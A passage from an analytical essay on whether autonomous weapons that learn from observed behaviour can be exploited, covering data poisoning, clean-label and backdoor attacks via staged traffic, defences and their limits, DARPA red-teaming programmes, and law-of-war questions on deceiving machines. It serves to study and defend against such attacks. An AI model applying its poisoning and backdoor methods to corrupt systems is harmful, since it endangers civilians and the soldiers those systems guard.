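4. The enemy can choose when to exploit the resulting error, and identical copies of the weapon fail together.
5. If nobody can stop the weapon, the error kills people.

The conclusion is that armies should not field such weapons, or should field them only within narrow limits. A complete ban is justified only if the premises hold wherever an army might use the weapon. If they hold only in some conditions, banning its use in those conditions would be enough.

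### Hand-written rules and frozen models

The first premise doesn't apply to many autonomous weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, points out that the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems run on fixed if-then rules. Engineers can trace why such a system fired, and an adversary can't change its rules by staging behaviour.

Weapons with fixed rules can also be exploited. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour. If a sentry post fires at any vehicle doing more than 50 km/h within 100 metres of the barrier, an attacker who works this out can avoid triggering it by driving at 49 km/h. Scharre's own example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes while automated trading programs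 reacted to one another. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, although independent research points to several causes of the crash.

An enemy can create weaknesses in a learned model by changing the behaviour it learns from. If a weapon follows fixed rules instead, the enemy can only look for weaknesses that already exist, and the designers can look for them too by reading the rules. But designers can't use fixed rules for tasks such as recognising a vehicle from a moving drone.

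Freezing a model stops it from learning from behaviour staged after the freeze, but the enemy may already have staged behaviour while developers were collecting the training data. Developers could avoid this by having their own soldiers act out every approach, but the recordings would then show only what those soldiers thought of doing. The Squad X detector had this problem when it missed Marines hiding under a cardboard box.

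The first premise therefore applies to only some weapons that use AI. Published accounts of fielded weapons don't describe strikes triggered by a model of enemy behaviour, so for now the argument mainly concerns weapons that armies might build.

### How much an enemy needs to know

An enemy may not know what a system records or what it learns from the recordings. A US Naval Institute article recommends concealing how and from whom an army collects its data. Published attacks often assume advantages that an attacker wouldn't have in a war. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) points out that some attacks require control of the entire training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, cites a comparison that found the success of many attacks depended heavily on the experimental setting.

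Secrecy gives less protection against benign demonstrations. The armed group at the checkpoint doesn't need to know whether the post measures speed, colour or time of day. If its driver rehearses the approach exactly as the attack will begin, the recordings will contain every feature the post could measure.

The group still can't be sure that the post has learned the intended lesson. If the group attacks too early, it loses its men and reveals its plan. It may have to spend weeks testing the post's reactions, and those tests could make the soldiers suspicious. Secrecy makes an attack slower and riskier, but not impossible. Secrecy also stops outside researchers from examining the data for faults, and an enemy who captures a weapon may learn much of what the army was hiding.

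### Defences against poisoning

The third premise depends on how well developers can defend a model. They can act before training, during it or afterwards.

Before training, they can track provenance by recording where each piece of data came from, who handled it and how they processed it. Hershkovitz explains that this helps investigators trace corrupted data and deters insiders, but it generates huge amounts of extra information and needs specialised infrastructure. Provenance tracking would not expose the pickup, because the record would correctly show that the post's own camera filmed it each morning.

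Developers can also filter out examples that look out of place, for instance by checking whether each label agrees with the labels of the most similar examples. This takes few resources and works against crude attacks such as swapped labels. Clean-label poisoning gets past the filter because the examples look normal. Hershkovitz adds that a strict filter may discard rare but genuine cases. At the checkpoint, it might remove the few ambulances, and the post would then be more likely to treat the next ambulance as a threat.

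Robust statistics, such as the median, reduce the effect of extreme values. Suppose 100 ordinary vehicles pass the 100-metre mark at an average of 20 km/h, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, and the enemy adds ten at 60 km/h. The average rises to 23.6 km/h. The median, the speed that half the vehicles exceed, stays below 21 km/h. The enemy would need to supply more than half the traffic to move the median to 60 km/h.

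But the armed group wants the post to learn that vehicles travelling at 60 km/h are harmless, which doesn't require changing the post's estimate of normal speed. Only the fast vehicles are relevant examples, and the group may be driving nearly all of them even if it accounts for just 9 percent of all traffic.

Another defence limits how much any one source can contribute. The post could count each vehicle only once a month, so 90 morning runs by the same pickup would count as three. The enemy could respond by using different vehicles, and the army would have to identify and track every civilian driver to enforce the limit.

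Limiting each day's influence avoids the tracking. Suppose developers split three months of recordings into 90 days, train a small model on each day, and have the models vote on whether to raise an alert. Staged behaviour on one day can change only one vote. If the models would otherwise vote 80 to 10 for an alert, the enemy would have to corrupt at least 35 days to force a tie. This guarantees protection against a short campaign, but the pickup came every day, so it could influence all 90 models. Each model also learns from only a ninetieth of the data and will usually be less accurate.

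In adversarial training, developers include altered inputs that the model tends to get wrong in its training data. AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security* recommends this for military systems, but it can make a model less accurate. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) found that it reduced the effect of one poisoning attack but cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76 to 48 percent, an error rate that would make a weapon dangerous even if no one attacked it.

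After training, auditors can examine the model itself. They can search for a small change to the input that reliably produces a particular answer, since this may be a hidden trigger. They can also look for parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary data, or alter an input and check whether the answer stays suspiciously stable. Hershkovitz reports that when less than 1 percent of the data is poisoned, many of the best detectors do only slightly better than chance.

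Developers who suspect a backdoor can try to remove it by retraining the model on data they trust. *GARD* (2026), which describes a method for models that match pictures with text, shows how clean that data has to be. Retraining on a trusted set of 20 images per category cut the success rate of one backdoor attack to 0.82 percent. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers put one poisoned image in the set's target category, and 69 percent when they put in two.

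People can check 20,000 photographs for strange marks and wrong labels. Assembling a trusted set of behaviour recordings is much harder, because a reviewer who watched the pickup stop at the barrier would have no reason to reject the recording.

*SoK* (2025), a comparison of backdoor defences, found that several worked well on small pictures of handwritten digits when little of the data was poisoned. Most were fragile on large, varied image collections, even with little poisoning. Many also made the model less accurate when there was no attack.

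The third premise therefore has good support for edited data. Nobody appears to have tested these defences against staged behaviour on a real road. Most of them depend on finding a fault in an example, but limits on influence don't, so they are more promising, at least against an enemy who can't keep up the deception for months.

### What DARPA has published

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), is unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name. Defences at the time tended to work only against particular attacks, and GARD aimed for defences against broad categories of attack, according to DARPA's *GARD* page.

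The programme made several resources public. Armory is a virtual testbed where researchers can try a defence against known attacks. DARPA (2021) explains that they can also change the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers poisoning as well as evasion. APRICOT is a set of images for testing physical adversarial patches. Google Research contributed deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise finding flaws.

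DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA official Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and added noise. Both examples concern what a system sees, not behaviour staged by an enemy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that GARD partly funded, concluded that research on poisoning and backdoors lacked controlled comparisons. Armory and the toolbox make such comparisons easier, but a defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one.

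The second programme, SABER, relies on red-teaming, in which friendly experts play the enemy and try to defeat a system. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced 24 months of exercises against autonomous ground and air systems in battlefield conditions, meant to show how an enemy could combine different attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results from the exercises.

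DARPA's *SABER* page acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so critics of these weapons can't treat laboratory success rates as predictions of how often the attacks would succeed in war. It also describes the risks to AI systems on the battlefield as "largely unknown", so an army can't claim to have shown that its weapons are safe.

Red-teaming tests the whole system's behaviour, so it could find a fault that people inspecting the data would miss. But it is slow and expensive, and a team that finds nothing may not have looked in the right place. The repeated failures of defended Go programs suggest that a determined search can still find a good deal after developers have fixed the known faults.

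### Whether to freeze or update the model

The main drawback of freezing a model is that it goes out of date. ARI describes how this affected Maven, the American targeting software, whose image recognition had learned from data collected in Afghanistan. When Americans tried to use it to follow refugee movements at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it wasn't useful until the developers added satellite images of Ukraine.

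The chatbot Tay, which kept learning from its users, is an example of the opposite risk. Hershkovitz recounts that it was producing racist messages and Holocaust denial within 16 hours of its launch, and Microsoft shut it down. People could tell from Tay's messages that something had gone wrong, but a sentry post that had learned to ignore fast pickups would appear to be working normally.

Periodic updates are a compromise. Suppose a model's errors do no harm when it is new, and the harm they do per month grows by *a* each month as conditions change. Suppose also that each update does an average harm of *r*, because some of the new data may be corrupt. If developers update every *T* months, the average harm per month is

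*C* = *aT*/2 + *r*/*T*

The first term is the harm from an ageing model, and the second is the harm from reopening it to adversaries' influence. The total is smallest when *T* = √(2*r*/*a*). With *a* = 1 and *r* = 8 in an invented unit of harm, the best interval is four months and *C* is 4.

So the choice is a trade-off, and the harm may be small enough to accept at some interval. But the enemy can raise *a* by changing tactics more often and *r* by staging more behaviour. If he quadruples both, the best interval is still four months, but the lowest possible harm rises from 4 to 16. The formula also treats *r* as constant, although a longer interval may give the enemy more time to stage behaviour.

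The enemy also faces a trade-off between keeping up a benign demonstration, which requires months of consistent behaviour, and changing tactics often. If the army moves its barrier and the attack has to take a new form, the earlier demonstrations may be wasted.

Developers can reduce *r* by testing each new version against a fixed set of attacks acted out by their own soldiers. If the old version reacted to a pickup that didn't brake and the new one doesn't, they can reject the update. This is probably the best defence against the pickup, because it detects the wrong lesson even when every recording is accurate. However, it covers only attacks the developers thought of.

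Even a perfect test can't supply information the post doesn't have. Suppose the group's driver brakes 30 metres from the barrier in every rehearsal, and the post has to fire at 100 metres to stop a bomb in time. At 100 metres, the rehearsals and the attack look identical, so a post that reliably stops the attack would also have fired on every rehearsal and on any innocent driver who brakes late.

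### When identical weapons fail together

The fourth premise is that an enemy can time a fault to do more harm. An accidental fault causes harm whenever the right conditions happen to arise, which may be rare. An enemy who has found or planted a fault can save it for a major attack, so a weapon that has worked correctly for years may fail when its army most needs it.

Armies also buy weapons in large numbers, and copies of the same model share its faults. Suppose each of an army's 100 sentry posts has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular dangerous fault, so that on average one post is faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more posts are faulty is less than one in a million. If all the posts run the same model, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are faulty.

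Scharre warns that a failure of this kind could cause mass fratricide, in which many weapons turn on their own side. The harm a failing weapon does depends on how hazardous its task is and how long people take to stop it. If each faulty post can fire at a new target every minute and soldiers need ten minutes to switch them all off, 100 posts could fire at 1,000 targets. Scharre contrasts this with the American Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F-18, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human involvement didn't prevent those deaths, but he argues that it kept single mistakes from leading to a long series of them.

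Armies could use a variety of models. USNI's article recommends that projects not share datasets, since every machine trained on the same corrupted data would have the same weakness, though it acknowledges that building separate datasets is difficult, expensive and slow. If five independent models each controlled 20 of the posts, the chance of all 100 being faulty would fall to one in ten billion.

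But the chance that at least one of the five models is faulty would rise to 4.9 percent. Using different models helps against an enemy who needs the whole line to fail at once, but an enemy who needs only one way through would have five models to choose from. The models' faults may also not be independent, because all five learn from the same drivers on the same roads. Even separately built Go programs shared KataGo's weakness.

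Armies could also copy stock exchanges, which use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre notes that a war has no regulator to call a pause, so armies would have to build their own circuit breakers. Each post could stop after two shots until a soldier resets it, which would reduce the 1,000 possible targets to 200. An enemy could respond by sending two decoys first to use up those shots.

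### Whether soldiers are harder to deceive

Egypt misled experienced Israeli analysts in 1973, so the fact that machines can be deceived isn't enough reason to reject them. The relevant comparison is with soldiers faced with the same trick. Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, whereas real soldiers memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm, and often fire at a position without choosing individual targets. He also expects that a machine would be just as sceptical of strange orders as soldiers are if it reasoned about its duties as well as they do.

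That might be true of such a machine, but it doesn't help a small classifier that measures a vehicle's speed and shape. Bogosian also points out that military equipment is generally well protected against hackers, which makes it harder to steal or edit data but has no effect on benign demonstrations.

People can draw on knowledge from outside the immediate situation, and Scharre uses the case of Stanislav Petrov to show what this can add. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov didn't have better sensors, but he knew something about nuclear strategy that the warning system couldn't use.

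One good decision doesn't show that people usually resist deception, and the Patriot crews made the wrong decision under pressure. But soldiers can ask a driver to step out, telephone the next checkpoint or act on a tip from a villager, so an enemy who wants to fool them has to control more than the traffic. Soldiers at different posts may also make different mistakes, although a shared belief can mislead a whole army, as it did in Israel.

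Nobody has published a test that exposes soldiers and a learned weapon to the same months of staged behaviour. If the weapon made fewer fatal errors than the soldiers in such a test, exploitability would be a much weaker argument against fielding it. Some of the argument would remain, because identical weapons could still fail together.

### The case for autonomous weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to be fast and precise, to keep soldiers out of danger, and to go on working when the enemy jams communications. Each benefit is real in some circumstances, but an enemy who adapts can take some of them away.

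Speed matters most in air defence. A salvo of missiles or rockets can arrive faster than people can respond to each one, so armies already use autonomous defences under human supervision. Deception does little to reduce this benefit, because a missile has to fly fast towards its target to hit it, and an enemy would find it hard and costly to make that look routine. Speed is a less reliable benefit at a checkpoint, where a post that fires within a second leaves soldiers no time to notice that a driver is frightened rather than hostile.

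Scharre credits precision-guided bombs and missiles with a dramatic reduction in civilian casualties. But precision helps a weapon hit whatever target a person or machine has selected. If a corrupted model selects a bus, better guidance makes the weapon more likely to destroy it. Precision is therefore a much better argument for last-mile guidance towards a target a person has chosen than for letting the weapon choose.

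Deception can't entirely remove the benefit of protecting soldiers, since an army that loses a machine instead of a person has saved a life. But remote-controlled weapons give much of the same protection, and a learned weapon that lets an attacker through endangers everyone it guards. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also object that a government that expects fewer of its own soldiers to die may find it politically easier to start a war, and the extra wars could kill more people than the machines save.

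Bogosian replies that body armour and medics also reduce deaths and injuries in war, and nobody wants to ban them. Assuming that civilians make up half of the dead, he estimates that robots would increase total casualties only if governments consider the difference between losing soldiers and losing machines to be more than a third of the total cost of war. He thinks total casualties could rise or fall. The estimate comes from an undergraduate paper and is very sensitive to its assumptions, but it shows that the objection depends on how governments weigh their losses.

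ARI considers jammed communications the strongest military case for autonomous weapons. A remotely controlled drone becomes useless when it loses its link, while an autonomous one can continue its mission. ARI adds that jamming also cuts off the person who could stop a mistake. The enemy often decides when and where to jam, so if he has planted a fault, he can cut the link just before using it. An army could program its weapons to hold fire or return to base when they lose contact, but the enemy could then stop them all with a jammer. Autonomy keeps most of its advantage under jamming when the weapon has a frozen model and a target that an enemy can't easily imitate or disguise.

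### Limits on where and what a weapon may strike

Armies could avoid much of the harm in the fifth premise by using autonomous weapons only against military objects in places without civilians, where an error is much less likely to kill a civilian. Scharre judged in 2016 that such use was probably already lawful in limited situations, such as undersea, if the army restricted the weapon's operation in time and space.

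This works only while the area stays empty of civilians. Fishing boats drift off course, and refugees take roads that an army thought nobody used. The weapon would need a short operating period and a small area, so that soldiers could check for civilians beforehand. Both restrictions make it less useful for long patrols, one of the reasons to want an autonomous weapon.

Empty areas also give an enemy more influence over a model that keeps learning, because few civilians add ordinary behaviour to the data. According to AFCEA's article, autonomous machines appeal most in enemy-held areas because these are the most dangerous for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most control over the surroundings there. A weapon limited to empty areas therefore needs a frozen model or tightly controlled updates.

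Even then, a weapon may ignore a real attack and leave its own side exposed. That is a serious military risk, but armies routinely accept that their equipment may fail. They have much less justification for exposing civilians to the opposite error, in which the weapon attacks when there is no real threat, because civilians gain little from the weapon and never agreed to the risk.

Exploitability is reason enough not to field a weapon that strikes people or ordinary vehicles because of how they behave, if no person can stop it and its model keeps learning from traffic an enemy can join. It is a weak reason not to field a missile defence system with fixed rules. The hardest cases are weapons with frozen models that search for and attack military vehicles in places where civilians rarely go. Whether armies should field those depends largely on how often an enemy can fool them in realistic conditions.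 SABER's exercises could help measure this if DARPA publishes the results.

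## Deceiving machines under the law of war

An enemy who misleads a weapon that learns from observed behaviour may not be breaking any law. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, forbids only a few kinds of deception. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel haven't joined it, but lawyers generally consider its core rule on deception to be customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

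### Ruses and perfidy

Article 37 of the treaty permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of IHL. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that trust. Examples are faking surrender, a wound or civilian status.

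Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an online legal guide, breaks the customary ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The deception concerns a protection that IHL itself provides.
2. It invites the enemy's confidence in that protection.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that confidence.
4. An enemy dies or suffers an injury as a result. The ICRC would add capture, as Article 37 does, but the United States would not.

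Damage to property doesn't satisfy the fourth condition. If an armed group fakes a surrender in front of an unattended sentry post and destroys only the machine, it hasn't broken the ban on perfidy, though it may have broken another rule. Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, explains that misusing a flag of truce or a red cross is illegal whatever the result, even if the aim is only to delay the enemy.

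### Whether a machine's confidence counts

The second condition is hard to apply to a machine. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, discusses an attacker who kills someone by sending malicious software to the victim's pacemaker, which accepts it as genuine. Most of the experts considered this perfidy, but others disagreed because "confidence presupposes human involvement".

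Price sides with the minority. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and software has no beliefs. It accepts an update because the file meets conditions that a programmer set. The rules for prosecuting perfidy in American military commissions and at the International Criminal Court both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price also points out that an army may lawfully use its enemy's passwords, because each side is responsible for guarding its own. He thinks armies should guard their software in the same way.

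Price acknowledges that his view has an awkward consequence. If the pacemaker's owner has to approve the update on his phone, the attacker has deceived a person and committed perfidy. If the device updates itself, the attacker hasn't committed perfidy, even though the owner dies in the same way. Price replies that the ban on perfidy exists so that enemies can trust each other enough to surrender, negotiate and spare civilians, and that deceiving a device doesn't damage this trust.

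Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, considered an enemy who fakes a white flag in front of an autonomous weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects one. She similarly doubted that the weapon could form the belief that Article 37 requires. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, also preferred the view that nobody can fool a machine, because it only executes its programming.

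By June 2026 both had moved to the opposite view. In *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in Articles of War in 2026, they and Samuel White, a legal researcher in Singapore, argue that existing law already covers deliberate deception of a machine. They imagine a convoy of robot vehicles that transmits the codes of a medical convoy. The enemy's software classifies it as protected and holds fire, and the convoy then releases loitering munitions that kill people. In their view, this counts as relying on the signal because the signal made the software hold fire.

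White, Kwik and Velenczei also describe a "compliance paradox". The more reliably a weapon respects protected signals, the easier it is to exploit by faking them. If the law allowed such faking, armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore the signals, which would endanger real medical convoys.

This reading fits the purpose of the ban better than Price's. An army that loses soldiers to a fake medical convoy will trust the next medical convoy less, whether the fake fooled a person or a machine. But the wording supports Price's reading better, and a defendant in a criminal trial could rely on the phrase "one or more persons". The dispute matters less if a person approves each strike, because the deception then reaches a person.

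### Military trucks and disguised soldiers

Suppose an army drives military trucks past a sensor every day until the system treats them as routine, and then attacks with the same trucks. This is almost certainly a lawful ruse. The trucks are openly military, and the army hasn't pretended that the law protects them. The system ignores them because they are common, so even the broad reading of confidence doesn't make this perfidy. Egypt's exercises before October 1973 were similar mock operations. If the trucks carried red crosses, the ruse would no longer be lawful, because the army would be falsely claiming legal protection.

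A system that sorts all traffic into "threat" and "civilian" may come to label the trucks "civilian". Kwik distinguishes between an enemy who knowingly gets himself labelled as protected and one who only wants the weapon to ignore him. An army that can't see inside the system usually doesn't know which label its behaviour will produce, so it would be hard to prove that it intended to abuse the law.

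Soldiers are in a much weaker legal position if they create the same effect by posing as civilians, as the armed group did when it sent a pickup to the imaginary checkpoint every morning. Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy. The rehearsals don't break the ban because they hurt nobody, but the final attack does if the group is still posing as civilians and kills a soldier who believes them. The ban also applies in civil wars. A ruling of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, quoted by Case Matrix Network, cites a Nigerian Supreme Court decision that rebels must not feign civilian status during military operations.

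If the post decides by itself whether to fire, the answer seems to depend on whether a machine's confidence counts. But the group also deceived people, because soldiers at the barrier checked the driver's papers. The Tallinn Manual considers an army that emails a false offer to surrender and days later ambushes the unit that comes to accept it. It treats the email as the cause of the deaths even if none of the victims knew about it. A prosecutor could argue that the rehearsals caused the deaths at the checkpoint in the same way, but this would be harder to prove because the deception worked partly through a trained model.

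### Teaching a weapon to fire at ambulances

An enemy could also stage behaviour that leads a weapon to treat ambulances as hostile, and might need only slow, ordinary driving. As in the earlier example, extra vehicles all travelling at the average speed would narrow the range of speeds the post accepts, so an ambulance going somewhat faster could start to look suspicious.

Deceiving the weapon in this way isn't perfidy, because the enemy doesn't invite it to treat anyone as legally protected. International humanitarian law places its strictest duties on attackers, so it matters whether the deception is an attack. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and neither driving slowly nor wearing sunglasses with a pattern that confuses a classifier is violent. However, Kwik notes that lawyers increasingly look at an act's effects, a change prompted largely by cyber operations.

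Kwik's test is whether the deceiver intended violent harm or could reasonably foresee it. He distinguishes five strategies, and the table shows how they apply to the checkpoint.

| What the deceiver wants | Example | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its own side | The post fires at an army patrol | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | The post fires at ambulances | Yes |
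| The weapon wastes its fire | The post fires at cars, trees or barrels | If he could reasonably foresee harm |
| The weapon holds its fire | The post ignores military trucks | Probably not |
| The weapon makes more errors of any kind | The army loses faith in the post and switches it off | If he could reasonably foresee harm |

An enemy who stages slow traffic to get ambulances shot is therefore attacking civilians, which the law forbids outright and may treat as a war crime. He also counts as an attacker if he only wants the post to waste ammunition but could foresee that people would be hurt or property damaged. The trucks belong in the fourth row. Some lawyers would count seriously weakening an enemy's military capacity as an attack, but Kwik thinks classifying it this way would make little practical difference, because a weapon that holds its fire adds little risk for civilians.

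How well an enemy can foresee the harm he causes depends on how soon it follows and how much control he has over it. Kwik imagines an enemy who poisons a system to make it more aggressive a month before the other army plans to use it. The enemy doesn't know where or how the army will use it, so he can't realistically estimate the civilian harm, and the poisoning is probably not an attack. A backdoor is the most likely to count as an attack, because the enemy chooses when and where to show the trigger. Staged traffic at a known checkpoint falls between the two. The enemy knows where the checkpoint is and who uses the road, but not exactly what the system there will learn. He can foresee the result more easily if the system learns in the field than if developers retrain it months later.

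If the deception is an attack, the deceiver must check that whatever the weapon will hit is a lawful target and take feasible steps to spare civilians. He must also give up the plan if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If he uses a backdoor, he might have to wait to trigger it until few civilians are nearby. If the deception isn't an attack, he doesn't have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but he must still take constant care to spare civilians and may not cause an obvious massacre.

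### The case for leaving responsibility with the weapon's user

The main contrary view comes from the Oslo Manual, a 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts, and from the legal scholar William Boothby. As Kwik reports it, the deceiver has an attacker's duties under the manual if he chooses what the weapon hits, or intends it to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If he only foresees indiscriminate strikes, he may breach lesser duties, but the army using the weapon is still the attacker. Boothby describes redirecting violence away from its intended target as a "parry", and someone who parries a blow isn't using the other side's weapon as his own.

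During the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that Britain wanted to divert the bombs from military targets, not to have English homes destroyed. Under his test, Britain would have had an attacker's duties if it could foresee those strikes. Under Boothby's test, only Germany would have had those duties, which seems fairer to a country trying to protect itself from bombing.

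Kwik goes further because an army often can't detect a deception designed to be invisible, so if the deceiver doesn't have to consider the civilians at risk, perhaps nobody will. This argument is a good one for staged behaviour, because the recordings look normal even to a careful inspector. But the argument also gives an army whose weapon kills civilians a reason to blame an enemy's deception. Kwik limits this danger by keeping the army's own duties in force even when the enemy has broken the law.

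None of these rules covers deception before a war begins. White, in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), points out that poisoning happens mainly in peacetime and that IHL doesn't apply to it retroactively once the harm appears. An army could drive trucks past a border sensor for a year before invading, and IHL would apply only to the invasion. White suggests turning to the Martens Clause, a principle that protects people in cases no treaty covers. He concedes that most lawyers think it applies only in war and that it wouldn't supply detailed rules.

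In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly poison its rivals' military AI, including in peacetime. He says it should follow international humanitarian law's principles on sparing civilians as a matter of policy, and warns that if a corrupted system killed civilians, its owner might blame the United States.

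### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Before an army uses a weapon that learns, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), the treaty has more than 170 parties, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it to. Neural networks are hard to review because their developers can't always explain why the networks act as they do.

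A review covers only one version of a weapon, but a weapon that learns keeps changing. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, cited by Scholz and Galliott in *AI in Weapons*, indicates that a state must review a weapon again if it modifies the weapon after the first review. If retraining counts as a modification, a weapon retrained every 90 days would need about four reviews a year. A post that checks a thousand vehicles a day and updates itself after each one would change 90,000 times between reviews, and nobody could examine every version.

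Reviewers could approve limits on how far the model may drift, but an enemy might achieve his aim within those limits. They could also insist on a frozen model. Buchan argues that reviews can help commanders understand how to use complex weapons lawfully, and Article 36 allows conditions on use. A state could therefore permit a learning post to alert soldiers but not to fire.

A review may also pass a model that an enemy has already poisoned. Kwik explains that reviewers could conclude in good faith that such a weapon was reliable. He would judge the army by how it gathered its data. A breach is easier to show if officials recklessly approved a model built from unsafe sources than if they took reasonable care and a sophisticated enemy still planted a backdoor.

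The duties continue once the weapon is in use. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. Kwik adds that an army must keep monitoring its weapons and intervene if they become dangerous to civilians, but he limits its responsibility to deceptions it could foresee and identify. An army can easily foresee that an enemy might stage behaviour, since American military researchers warned of deceptive examples in 2019, but it is hard to identify any particular recording as staged. An army that lets a weapon learn from traffic an enemy can join would therefore have little justification for not regularly testing what the weapon has learned.

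### Who answers for the strike

Suppose the post fires at an ambulance because of traffic the enemy staged. If the enemy commander intended this, he is responsible. But he may have wanted only to confuse the post. The soldiers who switched it on may have had no reason to suspect a fault, and the developers may have followed good practice. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so there may be nobody to convict.

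The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that such gaps make it wrong to use autonomous weapons. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for civilian deaths. He considered three candidates and rejected them all. The developers can't predict what a system will do once it learns from experience. The commander doesn't choose the system's targets, so blaming the commander for those choices would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer.

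One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they couldn't predict the result. An officer who places an unpredictable weapon beside a hospital is reckless whatever the weapon does next. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought blaming the officer becomes less fair as machines make more of the choices. But the officer's responsibility for taking the risk depends on what he knew, not on whether he chose the target, and he may have known that an enemy could influence what the weapon learned.

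The reply doesn't cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care. These also occur with ordinary weapons, for instance when a bomb's guidance fails through nobody's fault, but they may be more common and harder to investigate with weapons that learn. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes "distributed agency", in which people and machines act together through networked systems in many locations. An army could narrow the gap by recording who approved the data, each update and each deployment. A state can also owe compensation for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime, which may help the victims but doesn't punish anyone.

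### Weapons that recognise protected symbols

Scholz and Galliott propose using AI to prevent strikes. A person would choose the target as usual, and the weapon would abort the strike if it detected an unexpected red cross, protected site or sign of surrender. They call this "minimally-just" AI and consider it much easier to build than a system that reasons about everything the law permits. In one of their examples, a bomb with this ability might have turned away from a railway bridge when an unexpected passenger train crossed it.

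An enemy could exploit such a weapon by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. Scholz and Galliott reply that this is illegal and might even help the attacker, because a new red cross is conspicuous and officers could ask the Red Cross whether it is genuine. The weapon reacts only to unexpected symbols, so officers who had exposed a fake could still order the strike. Scholz and Galliott call the fake perfidy, but on Price's account it is improper use of an emblem unless it also leads to an enemy's death, injury or capture.

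Checking with the Red Cross wouldn't help against a pattern that the weapon classifies as a red cross but people don't notice. The law on such patterns is also less clear. Price doesn't consider using one perfidy, but suggests extending the ban on misusing emblems to images that a machine classifies as emblems. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat it as perfidy under existing law if the enemy used the pattern to kill.

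The evidence on whether such patterns work in practice is mixed. Scholz and Galliott describe an experiment in which a classifier mistook every altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A second team found no errors when it used software that first located the sign in the scene. Scholz and Galliott propose sharing code and images openly so that researchers can find and repair weaknesses, although this would also let an enemy practise on the same material.

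Errors are much less dangerous in a system that can only cancel strikes than in one that chooses targets. A fake symbol may make the system cancel a strike, which may endanger the army's own soldiers, but it doesn't make the weapon fire at anyone. If an enemy hides a real red cross from the software, the hospital is no worse off than it would be with an ordinary bomb, unless officers have come to rely on the software and check less carefully. These advantages would shrink if the system kept learning in the field, because an enemy could fake enough surrenders to teach it to ignore real ones.

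## Meaningful human control and whether it would catch a corrupted system

Many proposals for governing autonomous weapons rely on people to stop a weapon's mistakes. A person might approve each target, watch the weapon and intervene, or decide beforehand where and when it may operate. Each arrangement catches different errors, so an enemy who trains a weapon to err can aim for errors that the arrangement in use would miss.

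### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". His ministry had been less firm in a 2011 doctrine note, which described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire by itself would be "only a small technical step".

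The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" comes from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which criticised this ambiguity. Someone always sets a few parameters before a weapon starts its mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. Article 36 set three requirements:

- **Information.** The people planning an attack know the target area, the aim of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why an object came up as a target.
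- **Action.** A person does something deliberate to start the attack.
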